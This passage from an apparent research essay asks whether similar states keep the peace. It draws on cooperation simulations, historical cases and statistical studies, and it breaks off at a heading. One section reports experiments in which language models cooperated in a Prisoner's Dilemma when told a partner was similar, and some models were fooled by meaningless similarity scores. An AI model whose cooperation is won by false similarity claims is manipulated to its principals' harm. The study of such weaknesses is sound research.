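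Causal theorists can still use likeness when w is between 0.5 and 1, because each side then needs only to predict the other. A government inclined to wait can infer that a very similar government is probably inclined to wait too. But the inference supports distrust equally well, since a government preparing to strike because it fears an attack has reason to think that a similar neighbour is doing the same.

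### Favouritism based on visible tags

The example takes w and r as given. Researchers have used simulations to study how agents that do not reason about each other could come to favour similar others.

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated populations of 100 agents. Each agent had a tolerance and a visible tag, an arbitrary number between 0 and 1. In every generation, each agent had three chances to help a randomly chosen agent, and it helped if their tags differed by no more than its tolerance. Helping lowered the helper's score by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Agents with higher scores tended to leave more offspring, which inherited their parent's tag and tolerance except for occasional mutations. The agents had no memory and were unlikely to meet the same partner again, yet they helped in 73.6% of encounters across 30,000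 generations.

No group stayed dominant for long. Once most agents had nearly the same tag, a mutant could appear with a similar tag and a smaller tolerance. It received help from the majority and gave little back, so its descendants multiplied and replaced the old group. These descendants helped one another because they had inherited the same tag, until another mutant exploited them the same way.

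The result also depended on the settings. With two chances to help per generation instead of three, the rate of helping fell to 4.3%. With three chances, the rate was 73.5% when helping took 0.3 from the helper's payoff, 24.7% when it took 0.5, and 2.2% when it took 0.6. In the main version, helping took so little that an agent would have chosen to help if it valued others' payoffs at just over 0.1 of its own. Each of the two victors has a reason to wait only if it values the other's payoff at more than 0.5 of its own.

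A more serious problem is that tolerance could not fall below zero, so agents had to help anyone with exactly their own tag. When critics allowed agents to refuse identical partners as well, the rate of helping fell to about 1.5%. The size of the drop depends partly on how often mutations produce agents that refuse. A tag is useful only while the agents that display it help each other. Governments likewise cannot rely on the label "democracy" if any regime can claim it.

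In Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's 2006 model, in-group favouritism evolved although the model did not require agents to help their own kind. Agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. They inherited separate strategies for partners with the same tag and partners with a different one, so they could help everybody, nobody, only their own group or only outsiders. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) found that cooperation depended on children living close to their parents, and an agent's neighbours were therefore often its relatives. Later simulations produced more cooperation when researchers removed the groups.

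This weakens the model as support for the identity theory, because living near relatives can produce cooperation without any group labels. However, favouritism may not require inheritance. Hales and Edmonds (2018), in *Intragenerational Cultural Evolution and Ethnocentrism*, studied how it can arise when agents copy one another within a single generation. Copying is a closer parallel than inheritance to how governments change, since a government can imitate a successful neighbour.

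### Cooperation that depends on similarity

A tag may be unrelated to how its holder behaves. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies what happens when agents receive credible information about how similarly they make the decision at hand. Two players each submit a policy, such as a computer program, to play for them. Before acting, each policy receives a single number, possibly noisy, that measures how different the two policies are.

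In one of the paper's examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and its policy cooperates if the reported difference is at or below that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate. If one player then lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, its policy defects 20% of the time, which gains the player 0.2 on average. But the gap also makes the other policy defect 10% of the time, which loses the player 0.3. Neither player can do better by changing its threshold alone.

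This avoids the philosophers' dispute because the players choose their policies before the policies receive the number. A change of policy therefore affects how the other side behaves, and a causal decision theorist has no objection. The drawback is that someone must measure the similarity reliably. Two AI developers might be able to show that their systems run on the same code, but a government has no comparable way to show a neighbour how it will decide in a crisis.

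Similarity permits cooperation but does not guarantee it, because two players that always defect are also in equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. Under stricter conditions on the game and the measure, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff.

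They then trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation gave each player −1 and full defection −5. In 26 runs, the networks simply learned to respond to each other, and these runs generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. Of these 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77. The first set of runs failed because a policy of cooperating with similar policies benefits a player only if the other player already has one. Wendt's account of collective identity faces a similar difficulty because it requires some restraint before the identity can form.

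*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) models agents that do treat their own choices as evidence. An agent considering a change from an established practice assumes that its partner will make the same change with probability b and otherwise carry on as before. In the example of the two victors, established peace is stable if b is at least 2/3, and established fighting is stable if b is at most 3/4. These values differ from the earlier 6/7 because a partner that fails to match now keeps to its old practice instead of doing the opposite. On these assumptions, the victors need somewhat less similarity to keep a peace than to begin one.

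The same researchers had nine large language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told each how similar it was to its partner, using scores from 0 to 100%. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at a score of 0 and switched to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and its written reasoning tended to treat the partner's decision as separate from its own, much as a causal decision theorist would.

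The models that cooperated mostly cited their own payoff as the reason, and seldom the welfare of both players. Their cooperation is therefore evidence about r rather than w, and gives little reason to infer a shared identity. Some of it was also misplaced, because Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that supposedly came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. A false claim of similarity might therefore win a partner's cooperation, as a copied tag does in the simulations.

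### Shifting power, repeated dealings and third parties

The example assumes that the two victors will always be equally strong. Suppose instead that one of them is in decline and expects its share of the prize under peace to fall from 0.5 to 0.3. Even if the other side waits, waiting is now worth only 0.3 + 0.7w to the declining side, while striking is still worth 0.7 + 0.1w. It therefore prefers to wait only if w is more than 2/3, up from 1/2 before, and may otherwise attack while it still can. The rising side has no such motive, since it expects 0.7 under peace. A promise to keep sharing equally would remove the danger only if the declining side believed that its partner would honour it after growing stronger.

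Repeated dealings can work in the other direction. Suppose the victors face the same choice repeatedly, and each will wait until the other strikes, then strike in every later round. A side that strikes gains 0.2 at once but loses 0.1 in each round that follows. If the chance of another round is always at least 2/3, both do best to wait, even if w is zero. But the threat of retaliation works only if the victim survives the first strike with enough strength to carry it out. Repetition also does not ensure peace, since two sides that expect each other to strike in every round have no reason to stop.

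With more than two allies, each has more neighbours to worry about. Suppose that one attack is enough to start a general war, and that each of five allies must be 75% confident of peace before it will wait. If an ally thinks that each of the other four will wait with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, the chance that all four will wait is only about 66%, so it strikes. Similarity may also help less in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues found that language models had much more trouble using similarity scores to cooperate when a game had more than two players. Three or more allies can also split into camps. Two might care about each other enough to keep the peace between themselves and still combine to take the third one's share.

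## Historical cases of peace and rupture among states that were alike

The worked example assigned a number to each side's regard for the other, but historians have to infer that regard from what governments wrote, built and planned. A case study can show whether a sense of belonging came before a settlement or after it. Cabinet papers often record why a government held back, and military archives show whether its officers were still planning to fight a supposedly friendly state.

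Case studies also have a serious weakness because scholars usually choose cases whose endings they already know. A study of only lasting friendships will show that the friends had much in common, even if many enemies did too. Most cases also have several possible explanations. *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), by the political scientist Kupchan, reduces the selection problem by including failures. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, it covers 20 cases since the thirteenth century and traces relations from rapprochement, in which states merely coexist, through security community to union. The failures include the Iroquois Federation, which dissolved into warfare in 1777, according to The Christian Century. Kupchan concluded that a stable peace can end when states lack a common culture or similar social structures, or never build rules for settling disputes.

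All the states discussed below had much in common, so the useful comparisons are which threat they shared, whether it receded, whether they still prepared to fight each other, and what happened.

### Norway and Sweden after 1905

Norway and Sweden, which had closely related languages and the same Lutheran religion, shared a king from 1814 to 1905. Their union broke down over Norway's demand for its own consuls abroad. Prime Minister Christian Michelsen submitted his government's resignation to the Norwegian parliament on 7 June 1905, according to *1905*, a short history of the separation. King Oscar II could rule Norway only through a government, so parliament declared that he had ceased to function as king and that the union was over.

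Norway and Sweden prepared for war even after ninety years under one crown. *War or peace?* describes quite extensive preparations on both sides during the summer and autumn, something of an arms race, and small groups in each country who wanted war for the sake of national pride. Negotiators at Karlstad, Sweden, nearly gave up, but Norway eventually agreed to abandon its new border fortifications. Both governments accepted a neutral zone along the frontier and promised to send future disputes to arbitration in The Hague. They kept that promise in 1909, when a tribunal there settled a disputed sea boundary and gave Sweden the Grisbådarna fishing banks. Norway accepted the ruling.

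Lindgren (1959), in *Norway-Sweden*, holds that the two countries became a security community only after their union ended in 1905. Deutsch gave the same date, and Berg (2009), in *The Nineteenth Century Norwegian-Swedish Border*, tested it by studying the border before the separation. If people on both sides already expected peaceful change before 1905, the union may have helped create the security community. The mobilisation that year suggests that any such expectation was not yet dependable.

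Sweden and Norway had no common enemy to push them together at the time. Russia, the neighbour Sweden feared most, had just lost most of its fleet to Japan. When the First World War began in August 1914, the two governments assured each other in writing that the war would not lead either to act against the other. The expectation of peace was probably still forming, since they felt the need for a written assurance. It later survived considerable strain when Sweden let German soldiers cross its territory by rail while Germany occupied Norway, which many Norwegians resented for years.

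Norway joined NATO in 1949 and Sweden stayed out until 2024, so for most of the century the two had no treaty of mutual defence. The case is therefore unusually good evidence that a security community does not need an alliance. For that reason, *1905 and All That*, a paper on what might follow if Quebec left Canada, uses Norway and Sweden after separation as its model. The case is weaker evidence that shared identity kept the peace. Sweden would have gained little by conquering a country that did not want to be Swedish, and the neutral zone reduced the advantage of striking first. Both countries also feared the Soviet Union after 1945, so only the earlier decades test peace without a common threat.

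### Britain and the United States from the 1890s

Britain and the United States shared a language and similar legal traditions when they fought the War of 1812. They still shared both in 1861, when an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail steamer and the two governments came close to war. Likeness therefore can't explain why relations improved at the end of the century.

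Relations between Britain and the United States turned during a dispute over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. In 1895 the United States invoked the Monroe Doctrine, its policy of keeping European powers from extending their control in the Americas, and demanded that Britain accept arbitration. Britain eventually did. Kupchan concluded from this and his other cases that states make the first conciliatory move out of strategic necessity, and that altruism has little to do with it. Britain had strategic reasons to concede, since it faced several rivals in Europe and Asia and its admirals doubted that they could defend Canada against an American attack.

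Talk of kinship grew alongside these calculations. Arthur Balfour, a leading British minister, said in 1896 that war with the United States would have some of the horror of a civil war. Kupchan describes a public language of friendship and common heritage in the first decade of the 1900s, which eventually changed how people spoke about war between the two countries. By 1906 Britain had withdrawn its last regular garrisons from Canada. The concessions and the language reinforced each other, but the strategic need existed from the start.

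For more than a decade after Germany's defeat in 1918, Britain and the United States had no common enemy strong enough to force them together, which makes their case especially valuable. They competed over the size of their navies. In 1927 Winston Churchill told his cabinet colleagues that it was right to keep calling war with the United States unthinkable, but that everyone knew this was untrue. American officers were planning for such a war. The American Conservative's *The Myth of the Inevitable War* describes their plan to launch surprise attacks on Halifax and Vancouver, possibly with poison gas, and later to seize the mines around Sudbury, Ontario. The planners expected the British to respond by landing on the coast of Maryland or Delaware.

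The US government approved this plan in 1930, and its officers stopped developing it only in 1939. How much it counts against the theory depends on what preparing for war means. The same staffs wrote plans for war with many countries, including some they had no intention of fighting, and neither government massed troops on the Canadian border. The two governments also settled their naval rivalry by treaty, in 1922 and 1930. Sweden and Norway had made far greater preparations for war in 1905. Still, Adler and Barnett count war plans that leave out fellow members as one sign of a mature community. By that standard, Britain and the United States did not have such a community until more than forty years after the Venezuelan dispute.

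Britain allied with Japan in 1902, mainly against Russia, and the two later fought on the same side against Germany. Once those dangers had passed, the relationship collapsed in the early 1920s, and by 1941 the two were at war. Britain stayed at peace with the United States, with which it had far more in common, as the identity theory would predict. But a government that cared only about power could also have chosen the United States over Japan, because the United States was the stronger partner and wanted the Anglo-Japanese alliance to end, and Japan went on to invade China.

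### The North Atlantic states after 1991

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt* from his book, Kupchan writes that the democracies of North America and Europe first came together against Nazism, fascism and communism, and then formed much more than a military alliance. Risse-Kappen had made a similar claim and expected the community to survive the Soviet collapse. For about two decades, events matched his expectation. Most members cut their armies, and France and Germany did not arm against each other. NATO's institutions might explain much of this without any shared identity, though they did not stop Greece and Turkey, both members since 1952, from nearly fighting over two uninhabited islets in 1996.

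The strongest evidence that identity mattered to NATO comes from its beginnings. In *Why is There No NATO in Asia?*, Hemmer and Katzenstein (2002) asked why the United States built a multilateral alliance in Europe in the 1940s and 1950s but made separate agreements with its partners in Asia. They found that differences in power and threat explained part of the contrast, and argued that the rest came from how American officials saw themselves. These officials regarded Europeans as relatively equal members of their own community, and Asians as outsiders and in some respects inferiors.

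This supports the claim that a sense of community affects how governments design an alliance. It does not show that the same feeling would keep allies at peace without a common threat, since the Soviet threat was then at its height. The finding also suggests a weakness, because if the community's boundary depends partly on how one country's officials see it, their successors may draw it somewhere else.

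### The dispute over Greenland

Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, and the United States has kept forces there under a 1951 agreement. After returning to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump said repeatedly that the United States needed to control the island. In January 2026, he said that if he could not do it "the easy way" he would do it "the hard way" (Los Angeles Times, *'Agree to disagree'*, 2026). *Denmark sees 'fundamental disagreement' with U.S. on Greenland*, by Wass, Sjolin and Wienberg, reported that he had also declined to rule out military force, although Secretary of State Marco Rubio maintained that the aim was to buy the island. The Danish foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, left a meeting in Washington saying that a fundamental disagreement remained.

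On the day of that meeting, Denmark announced a larger military presence in Greenland, and several allies sent a few troops. WTOP News' *What's next for Greenland and Denmark after difficult meeting with Trump administration* (2026) reported that Germany sent 13 and Britain sent a single officer. The German defence ministry cited Russian and Chinese threats. Maria Martisiute, an analyst in Brussels, thought the deployment was also a political and military signal to the United States. So few soldiers could not have stopped an American landing, but they would have made it more embarrassing. If she is right, members of the alliance were very mildly deterring its leading member.

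Later that month, Trump announced the framework of a deal at Davos and dropped his threat of tariffs on the European countries that had opposed him, Drozdiak and McBride (2026) reported in *US, Denmark begin discussions over Greenland deal to assuage Trump*. The three governments signed an agreement in New York on 22 September 2026. Greenland's parliament approved it in November with 16 votes in favour and seven abstentions, according to Hindustan Times' *Denmark's parliament unanimously ratifies Greenland security deal with US*, and the Danish parliament followed on 19 November by 109 votes to none. Its main terms allow the United States to expand its existing base and open defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, and keep the island under Danish control, according to CBS News' *Greenland security deal with U.S. and Denmark OK'd by Danish lawmakers*. Trump has nevertheless claimed that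 the United States now "owns" Greenland. The Danish foreign minister said the deal removed all uncertainty over the territory but that trust in the United States needed rebuilding, Bryant (2026) reported in *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US*.

Polls suggest how far that trust had fallen. When the firm Epinion asked 1,053 Danes in late January whether they would call the United States an ally or an adversary, 60% chose "adversary" and 17% "ally", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Majority of Danes now see US as adversary* (2026). The poll probably exaggerates settled opinion, because it offered only two labels and came at the height of the crisis. A larger survey for the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found similar results months later. Jyllands-Posten's *Undersøgelse* (2026) reported that only one in ten of its 19,481 respondents in 15 countries considered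 the United States an ally. The share who expected American help if their country were attacked ranged from 12% in Spain to 37% in Poland, and was 20% in Denmark.

In Britain, 74% of people now call the United States a serious threat to world peace, up from 36% in 2024. Fear of other countries has not risen generally. Коммерсантъ's *Британцы стали больше бояться американцев* (2026), a report on the annual British Social Attitudes survey, puts the figure for Russia at 89%, almost unchanged, and for China at 62%, down from 69%. Yet Европейская правда's *Опрос* (2026), on the same survey, reports that 14% thought closer ties with the United States best served Britain's military interests and 39% chose the United States and Western Europe equally. If the same people answered both questions, at least 27% of them see the United States as a threat to peace and still want it as a military partner.

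None of these questions asked people whether they expected an American attack on their own country, which is the expectation that matters under Deutsch's definition. A country can be a threat to world peace because of what it does elsewhere, and refusing to defend an ally is very different from invading it. The Danish case is more serious because a president demanded an ally's territory and would not rule out taking it by force. For those weeks, Denmark could not dependably expect a peaceful outcome. It got one through negotiation, as members of a security community are supposed to, but the threat helped bring about the negotiation.

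The dispute is hard for Risse-Kappen's theory to explain because both countries were long-standing democracies. Defenders of the theory could reply that the American government no longer saw itself as part of the same community. That may be true, but they would need evidence of the change other than the threat itself, or no case could ever count against the theory. The dispute also happened while Russia was at war in Ukraine and most of NATO regarded Russia as a danger. A strong common threat, shared institutions and similar systems of government did not prevent one ally from threatening another.

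### ASEAN and the Thai–Cambodian fighting

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) began in 1967 with five members, two of which, Indonesia and Malaysia, had been fighting each other the year before. The members had different religions and forms of government, but they shared a fear of communism at home and, after Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, a worry about Vietnam. That threat receded at the end of the Cold War, and ASEAN admitted Vietnam in 1995 and Cambodia in 1999.

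Amitav Acharya, who applies Deutsch's concept to Southeast Asia, describes ASEAN as a community in the making that rests on norms of conduct. Members consult one another, seek consensus, stay out of each other's internal affairs and renounce force. Acharya's *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?* (2005) makes a similar argument against Hemmer and Katzenstein, who he thinks pay too much attention to American perceptions. It attributes the lack of an Asian NATO to a norm against collective defence that Asian governments developed themselves. If he is right, these governments tried to build peaceful relations without the usual institutions of an alliance. ASEAN's founding members have quarrelled often since 1967 but have not gone to war with one another.

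Thailand and Cambodia did not show the same restraint, though both are kingdoms with Theravada Buddhist majorities. They have long disputed the land around several ancient temples on their border. In July 2025 they fought for five days with artillery and rockets, and Thailand used fighter jets. Dozens of people died and about 300,000 fled their homes. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, hosted the talks that produced a ceasefire, while the United States pressed both sides by threatening their trade deals. Fighting resumed in December and lasted almost three weeks, until a second ceasefire on the 27th.

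Cambodia and Thailand, both members of ASEAN, used large-scale force against each other, so the pair was plainly not a security community. It is less clear that a community broke down, because the two armies had also exchanged fire between 2008 and 2011, which suggests that Cambodia's membership had never produced dependable expectations of peace. The fighting counts against the idea that accepting a set of norms is enough to keep the peace. Cambodia wanted the International Court of Justice to decide the dispute, as it had decided the ownership of one temple in 1962, but Thailand does not accept the court's jurisdiction. A common heritage did not help either, because each country claimed the temples as its own.

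### The Sino-Soviet split

The Soviet Union and Communist China are the best-known example of similar states falling out. In *Explaining Peaceful Change Without Democracy*, Koschut (2019) argues that the two had formed a pluralistic security community before they split, and that democracy is therefore not necessary for one.

The Soviet Union and China shared Marxism-Leninism, single-party rule and a hope of world revolution. In 1950 they signed a treaty against their common enemies, the United States and Japan. Koschut dates their security community from Stalin's death in 1953. He excludes the earlier years because Stalin treated China as a subordinate and made it pay for the Soviet weapons it used in the Korean War. After Stalin died, the new Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, visited Beijing and greatly increased Soviet aid. Thousands of Soviet advisers worked in Chinese ministries and military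 bases. The Soviet Union supplied fighter aircraft, missiles and nuclear technology, and China opened its first reactor in 1958.

Koschut reports that neither China nor the Soviet Union prepared for war against the other between 1953 and 1960. He also finds signs of a common identity in the language of the time, such as the statement "Attacking China means attacking the Soviet Union." He argues that both leaders had domestic reasons for restraint because they depended on party officials who could hold them to account.

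The transfer of nuclear technology is Koschut's best evidence, because a government that feared its neighbour would be unlikely to help it build a reactor. The lack of war planning is weaker evidence, because both countries still expected trouble with the United States. Koschut also holds that sameness can hardly explain a security community without a common "Other" to define it. Seven years is also a short period, though Deutsch set no minimum.

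The Sino-Soviet alliance broke down in stages. In February 1956 Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes without consulting Mao Zedong, whose own authority at home depended partly on Stalin's example. The two parties then argued over doctrine and over Khrushchev's wish for peaceful coexistence with the United States. These disagreements did not end the partnership at once. Cooperation increased, and in 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to supply more nuclear technology so that China could build its own bomb.

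Relations became much worse in 1958, when the Soviet Union proposed a joint fleet of nuclear submarines and jointly run radio stations on Chinese territory. Mao took this as an attack on Chinese sovereignty. Later that year China shelled two islands held by Taiwan without warning the Soviet government, which was already slowing its nuclear assistance because Mao spoke so lightly of nuclear war. In July 1960 Khrushchev withdrew all Soviet advisers. New economic agreements in 1961 only paused the decline in relations. China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and by 1968 the Soviet Union had 22 divisions along the border and in Mongolia, facing 47 lightly armed Chinese divisions. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border in March and August 1969, after which both governments expected war and prepared for it.

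Realists explain this as an ordinary alliance that stopped serving its members' interests. Khrushchev wanted calmer relations with the United States, while Mao wanted support against Taiwan and nuclear weapons of his own. That explains the end of Soviet aid well, but it explains less well why two governments that still regarded the United States as their chief opponent put so many troops on their common border. On Koschut's account, the founding beliefs had also become the subject of the dispute. Each party accused the other of betraying communism, and neither could concede the point without weakening its claim to rule at home. Koschut also warned that a shared ideology may justify force in the name of purity. In 1968 the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, a fellow communist state, on the ground that it was defending socialism, and Chinese leaders had to consider whether the same argument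 might be used against them.

The two states still faced a common threat when they fell out. It had given them a reason to unite, but they came to quarrel over how to deal with it.

### Pan-Arab unity and the two Ba'ath parties

Pan-Arab nationalists held that Arabs were a single nation and that the borders between them were artificial. In 1958 Egypt and Syria merged to form the United Arab Republic, but leaders who supported a single Arab state had not agreed to let someone else run it. Egyptians took most of the important positions under President Gamal Abdel Nasser, and in 1961 Syrian officers seized power in Damascus and withdrew Syria from the union.

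Syria and Iraq provide a stricter test because the same party ruled both. The Ba'ath Party was founded in Damascus in the 1940s, and the first word of its slogan was "unity". In early 1963 it took power in Iraq and, a few weeks later, in Syria, but it lost power in Iraq that November. In 1966 a faction of the Syrian party overthrew the old leadership and drove out the party's founder, Michel Aflaq. When the Ba'ath returned to power in Iraq in 1968, it sided with Aflaq and the expelled leaders. Each country then had a party command that claimed authority over the whole Arab world, including the other country.

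Syria and Iraq had a common enemy in Israel throughout this period, and Iraq sent troops to help defend Syria in 1973. In 1975, Iraq complained that too little water was reaching it while Syria filled the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, and both moved troops towards their border. When Egypt's negotiations with Israel left Syria more exposed in 1978, Syria and Iraq opened talks on a union, as balance-of-threat theory predicts. The talks collapsed in July 1979, when Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq and accused Syria of plotting with his rivals, some of whom he executed. Syria supported Iran when Iraq invaded it in 1980, and sent soldiers to join the American-led coalition against Iraq in 1990.

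Syria and Iraq never fought a full-scale war, but neither could rely on the peace. Their similarity probably made relations worse, as Walt's argument about movements like theirs would predict, because Syria's government could offer dissidents inside the Iraqi ruling party the same creed under a different leader. Doctrine was not the only cause, since they also had ordinary disputes over water and oil, but those disputes don't explain why plans for unity alarmed the leaders who had proposed them.

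### Comparing the cases

| Case | Common threat | Preparation to fight each other | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway and Sweden | None pressing in 1905; the Soviet Union later | Extensive in 1905, then a neutral border zone | Peace since 1905 |
| Britain and the United States | Germany, until 1918 and again from the 1930s | American war plan until 1939 | Peace since the 1890s |
| North Atlantic states after 1991 | Soviet Union, gone in 1991; Russia again from 2014 | Little between most members; small deployments to Greenland in 2026 | Peace, but an American threat against Denmark |
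| Thailand and Cambodia in ASEAN | None of comparable strength by 2025 | Armed forces on a disputed border | Fighting in July and December 2025 |
| Soviet Union and China | United States, still present | None found for 1953–60; massive by 1968 | Border fighting in 1969 |
| Syria and Iraq under the Ba'ath | Israel, still present | Troops towards the border in 1975 | Lasting hostility without full-scale war |

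Every pair in the table was very much alike, so likeness does not explain why some stayed at peace and others broke apart. Britain and the United States were about as similar in 1812, when they went to war, as in 1912, when they were at peace. A common enemy doesn't explain the difference either. China and the Soviet Union fell out while they still had one, as did Syria and Iraq, whereas Norway and Sweden, like Britain and the United States, stayed at peace through years without one. These cases are a problem for the view that only fear holds allies together, though a larger set might look different.

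A practice of restraint fits these cases better. Norway and Sweden had a neutral zone and a tribunal, and Britain and the United States used arbitration and naval treaties. Khrushchev and Mao restrained themselves for some years, but they had no accepted procedure for settling disputes over radio stations or doctrine, and party congresses became a place for public attacks. One could object that arbitration works only for governments that already want peace, in which case it doesn't explain why they stay at peace. The Karlstad agreement is some evidence against this, because Norway and Sweden accepted it while both were preparing for war. ASEAN's rules against the use of force were not enough for Thailand and Cambodia, which had no method of settling their border that both would accept.

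The Sino-Soviet and Ba'athist ruptures involved a contest for leadership, but rupture can happen without one. Thailand and Cambodia were fighting over territory, and neither hoped to lead the other. The United States wanted Greenland, which Denmark already governed. Peace can also survive a change in which state comes first. The United States overtook Britain as the world's leading power, and Britain gave way without a fight. British ministers could let that happen because their right to govern Britain did not depend on being first. Mao's position at home, by contrast, depended on his standing as an interpreter of communism, and the leaders in Damascus and Baghdad each claimed to speak for all Arabs. How much a ruler would lose by coming second probably mattered more than the rivalry itself.

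The cases also fit another explanation. Both of the long-lasting peaces were between countries with elected parliaments, and the two worst breakdowns among the ideological allies were between dictatorships. Elected governments may be better at settling disputes for reasons unrelated to leadership or creed. Six cases are too few to separate the two explanations, especially since the countries without elections also had the leaders with the most to lose.

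## Statistical studies of states and experiments with people

The two states in each historical case were similar, so the cases cannot show whether similar states fight more or less often than dissimilar ones. Testing that requires counting every pair of states, including the great majority that never quarrelled. Political scientists usually count pair-years, so France and Spain in 1975 are one observation and France and Spain in 1976 are another. They then look for features of a pair that are correlated with a new conflict in a given year.

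### Do states with a common culture fight less?

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2006), in *Identity and Conflict*, tested Samuel Huntington's claim that the most dangerous conflicts after the Cold War would be between peoples of different civilisations. They point out that listing wars between civilisations proves little, because most pairs of states belong to different civilisations. By Huntington's own classification, such pairs made up 84% of pair-years (one pair of states observed for one year) but only 63% of military disputes. Pairs from the same civilisation had a dispute in 1.21% of years, compared with 0.40% for pairs from different civilisations.

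This threefold gap is also misleading, because similar states are often neighbours, and neighbours have more to quarrel over and can reach each other with an army. Gartzke and Gleditsch therefore used regression, which estimates how each feature relates to the risk of conflict while holding the others constant. They studied 470,477 pair-years from 1950 to 2001, covering states with more than 250,000 inhabitants, and recorded when a militarised dispute began, meaning that one state threatened, displayed or used force against another.

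They counted two states as alike if both had the same largest language, religious or ethnic group. About 4% of pair-years matched on language, 3% on ethnicity and 37% on religion. They also held constant distance, a common border, democracy, wealth, trade, relative economic size, alliances, the presence of a major power, and how long the pair had been at peace. The table converts some of their estimates into odds.

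| Feature of the pair | Odds of a new dispute, multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Same main language | 1.5 |
| Same main ethnic group | 1.4 |
| Same main religion | 0.7 |
| Allied | 0.8 (weak evidence) |
| Less democratic member moves from the lowest to the highest democracy score | 0.4 |
| Neighbours | 7.7 |

Pairs of states that share a language or an ethnic group tend to have more disputes, while pairs that share a religion tend to have fewer. The odds of a dispute are about 1.4 times as high for a pair that shares all three as for a pair that shares none. Similarity therefore does not generally protect states from disputes, and its effects are small compared with the effect of being neighbours.

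Gartzke and Gleditsch suggest that very similar states have more to compete for, especially legitimacy. The governments in Beijing and Taipei both claimed to be the true China, and several nineteenth-century states competed to lead the German-speaking peoples. The risk of a dispute also rises when the group that dominates one state is the second-largest group in the other, as Russian speakers are in Latvia. For otherwise typical neighbours whose main religions differed, the model gives a 1.5% chance of a dispute in any year after 1992. With such minorities across the border, the chance rises to 5.6%. People on both sides of that border may feel strongly that they belong together, which gives one government a reason to interfere in the other's affairs.

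The result for religion depended on the religion. Compared with a religiously mixed pair, two mainly Christian states had about half the odds of a dispute, and two Buddhist states had more than twice the odds. Gartzke and Gleditsch suspected that some religious groupings had developed what Deutsch called a we-feeling and others had not. As a rough measure of this feeling, they added to their model how similarly two states voted in the United Nations General Assembly. States that voted alike had fewer disputes, and the lower risk between Christian states disappeared once the model included voting. They concluded that similarity calms relations only where a sense of community has developed.

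That conclusion agrees with Deutsch, but UN votes are a poor measure of belonging. Two governments may vote alike because they fear the same enemy or depend on the same patron. They may also vote alike because they are already on good terms, in which case the votes result from the peace. The regression may also understate the effect of shared identity. If a sense of community leads states to trade and form alliances, and those ties keep the peace, then holding trade and alliances constant hides part of its effect.

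Most militarised disputes fall well short of war, and some concern fishing boats. Gartzke and Gleditsch suggest that similar states may start small contests because they expect them to stay small. Two such states could have many disputes and still dependably expect none to become a war. This can explain only part of the pattern, though, because Gartzke and Gleditsch got similar results when they counted only disputes in which people died.

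### The peace between democracies

The best statistical evidence for peace among similar states concerns their form of government. Democracies have rarely if ever fought wars against one another, although they have fought many against other kinds of state. In the table, the odds of a dispute are about 60% lower when both states are fully democratic than when at least one has the lowest possible democracy score.

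Some of the peace between democracies has nothing to do with democracy. There were few democracies before 1914, and many were too far apart to fight. Democracies also tend to be rich and to trade heavily with each other. In Gartzke and Gleditsch's model, the odds of a dispute are about a quarter lower when trade is higher by one percentage point of GDP. Democracies are still more peaceful with each other when researchers hold distance and trade constant.

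A common enemy is harder to rule out as an explanation for peace between democracies. Most observations of democratic pairs come from after 1945, when the United States led most of the world's democracies against the Soviet Union. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa, in *Polities and Peace* (1995), found that democracies had significantly fewer serious disputes with each other only in that period. They thought the common interests of the Cold War explained this better than democracy did. Controlling for alliances does not fully answer their objection, because two states can fear the same enemy without signing a treaty.

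In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that an unmeasured cause could explain away the association between democracy and peace only if it were 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. Fear of the Soviet Union probably does not meet that test, since Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and many other undemocratic governments feared it too. Democracy, or something very closely tied to it, therefore probably makes war less likely.

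Peace between democracies may have causes other than a shared identity. Elected leaders may avoid hard wars for fear of losing office, or open debate may make their intentions easier to read. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) question the usual assumption that similarity of government always has the same effect. In related work, they argue that democracies are eager to ally with one another when they are scarce, but less so as they become common and other differences matter more. If they are right, a common form of government binds states partly because it sets them apart from others, and a world of democracies might divide over some other difference.

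Researchers disagree about whether democracies also make better allies. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz found in 1996 that alliances between democracies lasted longer than others, and Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely to break their alliance commitments in wartime. But Gartzke and Gleditsch found in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid. They argued that elections and shifting majorities make it hard for one government to bind the next. The disagreement comes partly from how each study counts a broken promise, such as whether an ally that stayed out of a war had promised to join it. These findings all concern help against an outsider, and a government that would not fight for its neighbour may still be very unlikely to attack it.

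### Rivalry and shared tasks at a summer camp

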